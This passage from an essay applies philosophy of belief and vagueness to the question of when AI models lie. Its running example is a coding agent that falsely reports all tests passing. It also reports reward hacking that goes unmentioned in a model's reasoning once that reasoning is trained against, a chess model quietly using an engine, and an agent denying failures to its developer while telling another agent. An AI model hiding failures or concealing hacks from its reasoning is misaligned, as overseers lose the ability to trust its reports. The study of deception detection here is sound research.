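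A false statement can also be a habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. They raise the same question about a model that researchers rewarded for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It could have been hiding its reasons or acting on a learned reflex. The coding agent's "all tests pass" could also be a reflex.

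### Unknown goals and a forgotten keycard

To infer beliefs from behaviour, we need some idea of what the agent wants. Smith and colleagues point out that we can fairly safely assume animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate, but nobody knows what a language model wants, if it wants anything.

A model that only chats also gives us little behaviour apart from its statements. If a man says a safe is empty and then takes money out of it, we trust his action over his words. If a chat model contradicts itself, we have only the two statements, and it isn't obvious which expresses its belief. MASK always takes the neutral statement as the belief. The coding agent is easier to judge because it also edits files and runs commands.

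Even when we know roughly what someone believes, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. In an example from Smith and colleagues, someone arrives at the office without a keycard and says it is at home. Many propositions fit, such as that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on a flat surface somewhere, and there may be nothing that makes one of them the real belief.

A belief ascription needs to be only exact enough to show whether the belief conflicts with the statement. If the person tells the guard that a thief took the card, they are lying whichever of these propositions they believe. If they say "It's on my bed", they are lying if they believe it is in a coat pocket, but not if they believe only that it is on a flat surface somewhere.

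### Possible remedies

As one remedy, Smith and colleagues consider looking for any statement a model believes to be false, whether or not it meant to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce than lies, and a detector for them would catch every lie. But researchers would still have to know what the model believed and decide whether lines in a story count.

Researchers could instead try to give a model a known belief by training it on invented documents. But as the work on implanted facts showed, they then have to check whether the model came to believe what the documents claim, which is the original problem.

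A lie detector could also be tested without labelling individual statements. Two equally good players of a game that rewards lying, such as Werewolf, should each win half the time. If one player gets a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector probably works. But it might only have learned to recognise the werewolf. Models may also need to write out their reasoning to lie well, and a player who could read that reasoning wouldn't need a detector.

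Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents in realistic tasks, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. But realistic tasks also allow more innocent explanations of its actions.

The most direct remedy is to read what a model writes while it is thinking. If the coding agent wrote "I'll hide the two failures", the developer could confidently call its report a lie. But this method can't detect deception that the model doesn't write down, and training can make such unwritten deception more common.

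Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run that wasn't part of any production model to estimate the effect of putting direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning. During training, words about reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of reward hacking in its solutions increased by 26%, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, so the pressure was probably responsible.

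Suppose the number of hacks grew at the same rate as the signs of hacking. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, so someone who read only its reasoning would have thought its behaviour was improving.

The same mismatch can also arise when training includes a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its original outputs. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models trained this way that learned to hack while their reasoning was about really solving the problem. So if the coding agent's reasoning never mentions hiding the failures, that is only weak evidence that it was honest.

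### A test from the philosophy of vagueness

None of these remedies produces a single correct interpretation. Philosophers who study vagueness can reach some firm conclusions without one by using supervaluation, which Kit Fine developed in "Vagueness, Truth and Logic" (1975).

The word "tall" has no exact cut-off. Suppose any cut-off between 175 and 185 cm is reasonable for men. A man of 190 cm is tall on every reasonable cut-off, so it is true that he is tall. A man of 165 cm is tall on none of them, so it is false that he is tall. For a man of 180 cm, the answer depends on the cut-off, so it is neither true nor false that he is tall. But it is true that he is either tall or not tall, because that holds wherever we put the cut-off.

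We can treat interpretations like cut-offs. A claim about what an agent believed, or whether it lied, is settled as true if it holds on every acceptable interpretation, settled as false if it holds on none, and open otherwise. This extends Davidson's idea that the facts about what a speaker means are whatever all good interpretations agree on.

An open verdict can be a case of underdetermination, which more evidence might settle, or of indeterminacy, which it wouldn't.

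Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, describes a real case in which the verdict depends on how a phrase in the prompt is interpreted. OpenAI's model Astra received a prompt saying that the test would measure "your ability" to beat the best chess programs. In all 20 games, it used a chess engine available on the computer and never mentioned this in its final output. It won 19 games and drew the other. Using the engine was within the rules if "your ability" includes the tools a model has, and cheating if it doesn't. When Hoang added a definition limiting the phrase to the model's own thinking, Astra didn't use the engine in any of five attempts.

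Both interpretations of the first prompt seem acceptable, so it is open whether the model cheated, but it clearly used an engine and didn't say so. The second experiment doesn't show how the model understood the first prompt, because the definition may have worked only as a ban on engines.

### Did the coding agent lie?

The developer has five main interpretations of the agent's report to consider:

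| Interpretation | What the agent believed or meant | Did it lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | It was confident that all 214 tests passed | No |
| Indifferent | It thought they probably passed, and didn't care enough to check | No |
| Loose wording | It meant only that it had dealt with the tests, and believed that | No |
| Habit | It wrote the usual ending without expressing any belief | No |
| Dishonest | It believed that some tests still failed, and wanted to hide this | Yes |

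Which of these are acceptable depends on the evidence. Here is how the verdicts change in five versions of the case:

| What the agent did | Was it confident that all tests passed? | Did it lie about whether they passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Never ran the tests | Open | Settled: no |
| Read the failure log, then changed the code and didn't rerun the tests | Open | Open |
| Did the same, and later avoided the date module | Settled: no, after some checks | Open |
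| Reran the tests after its change and read that two still failed | Settled: no | Open |
| Did the same, then told another agent about the failures but denied them to the developer | Settled: no | Settled: yes |

An agent that never ran the tests had seen no failures. Lewis's principle of charity therefore gives us no reason to think it believed that any tests failed, and it didn't lie about the results. But "all tests pass" also suggests that the agent had run the tests, and the record of its commands, which included no test run, was in its context window, so it is an open question whether it lied about having checked. As with the rodents in the church, the developer has to be clear about which proposition is in question.

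In the original case, the agent had read the failure log before it changed the code. It could reasonably have thought the change had fixed both failures, one, or neither, so all five interpretations are acceptable. Under all of them, either the agent was confident without good evidence, or it wrote something it was not confident of in the sense the developer would understand. The developer can fault the report without knowing which is true.

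Suppose the developer asks for a calendar feature, and the agent writes new date code instead of using the module it has just reported fixing. This suggests that it didn't trust the module, but the module may only have been awkward to use. To check, the developer can start copies of the agent from just before the report, in case it became doubtful only later, and show some of them a test run in which everything passes. If those copies use the module and the others avoid it, awkwardness isn't the reason. Even if these checks rule out the careless interpretation, the indifferent one remains. An agent with credence 0.6 that the tests pass also has good reason to avoid the module, so avoiding it is evidence of doubt but not of a lie.

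If the agent reran the tests after its change and saw that the same two failed, it can't have been confident that they passed unless it overlooked the latest output. The careless and indifferent interpretations are no longer acceptable. But the agent might have meant that all the tests it considered relevant passed, or written its usual ending.

The developer can rule out loose wording by asking how many of the 214 tests fail now. If the agent answers "none", it has denied the failures outright. The developer can rule out habit by checking whether the agent gives a different audience the same report. Suppose the agent tells a second agent to work around the two failures, but tells the developer that there are none. Its report then depends on who will read it, and the only acceptable interpretations left are ones on which it lied.

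Those interpretations can still differ in many ways. One might give the agent a credence of 0.01 that the tests pass, and another 0.03. The word "believes" is vague too, but if the cut-off for believing that a statement is false can reasonably be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.3, both credences are below it. A credence of 0.2 would be below some reasonable cut-offs but not others, so it would leave open whether the agent lied.

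Putnam's permutations don't change the verdict either, because they change what the agent's words and beliefs are about in the same way.

### Which interpretations are acceptable?

One objection is that "acceptable" brings back Haugeland's problem, since an acceptable interpretation is one that makes enough sense. If nobody can define "enough sense" exactly, it is also impossible to say exactly which verdicts are settled.

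That is true, but the test can work without an exact definition. In the earlier example with invented scores, the careless interpretation scored 0.4 on Charity and 0.9 on Manifestation, and the indifferent one scored 0.9 and 0.5. Suppose an interpretation is acceptable if it scores highest on some reasonable weighting, and any weight for Charity between 0.35 and 0.65 is reasonable. The two interpretations tie at a weight of 0.44, so each scores highest in part of the range, and both are acceptable.

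Now suppose that the agent reran the tests and saw the failures. The careless interpretation's score on Charity might fall to 0.05, while a rival on which the agent didn't believe its report scores 0.95. If we leave the Manifestation scores at 0.9 and 0.5 and call the weight of Charity *w*, the totals are:

- careless: 0.05*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.85*w*
- rival: 0.95*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.5 + 0.45*w*

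These are equal when *w* is about 0.31, which is outside the range. The rival is therefore better on every reasonable weighting, which settles that the agent didn't believe its report. Moving the lower end of the range from 0.35 to 0.32 or 0.40 wouldn't change either verdict. Someone who thought a weight of 0.25 was reasonable would disagree about the second verdict, but would have to explain why what the agent had just read should count for so little.

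A developer who is unsure whether an interpretation is acceptable can include it. Adding an interpretation can turn a settled verdict into an open one, but not the reverse. This way, the developer may miss some real lies but won't call a report a lie just because the list of interpretations was too short.
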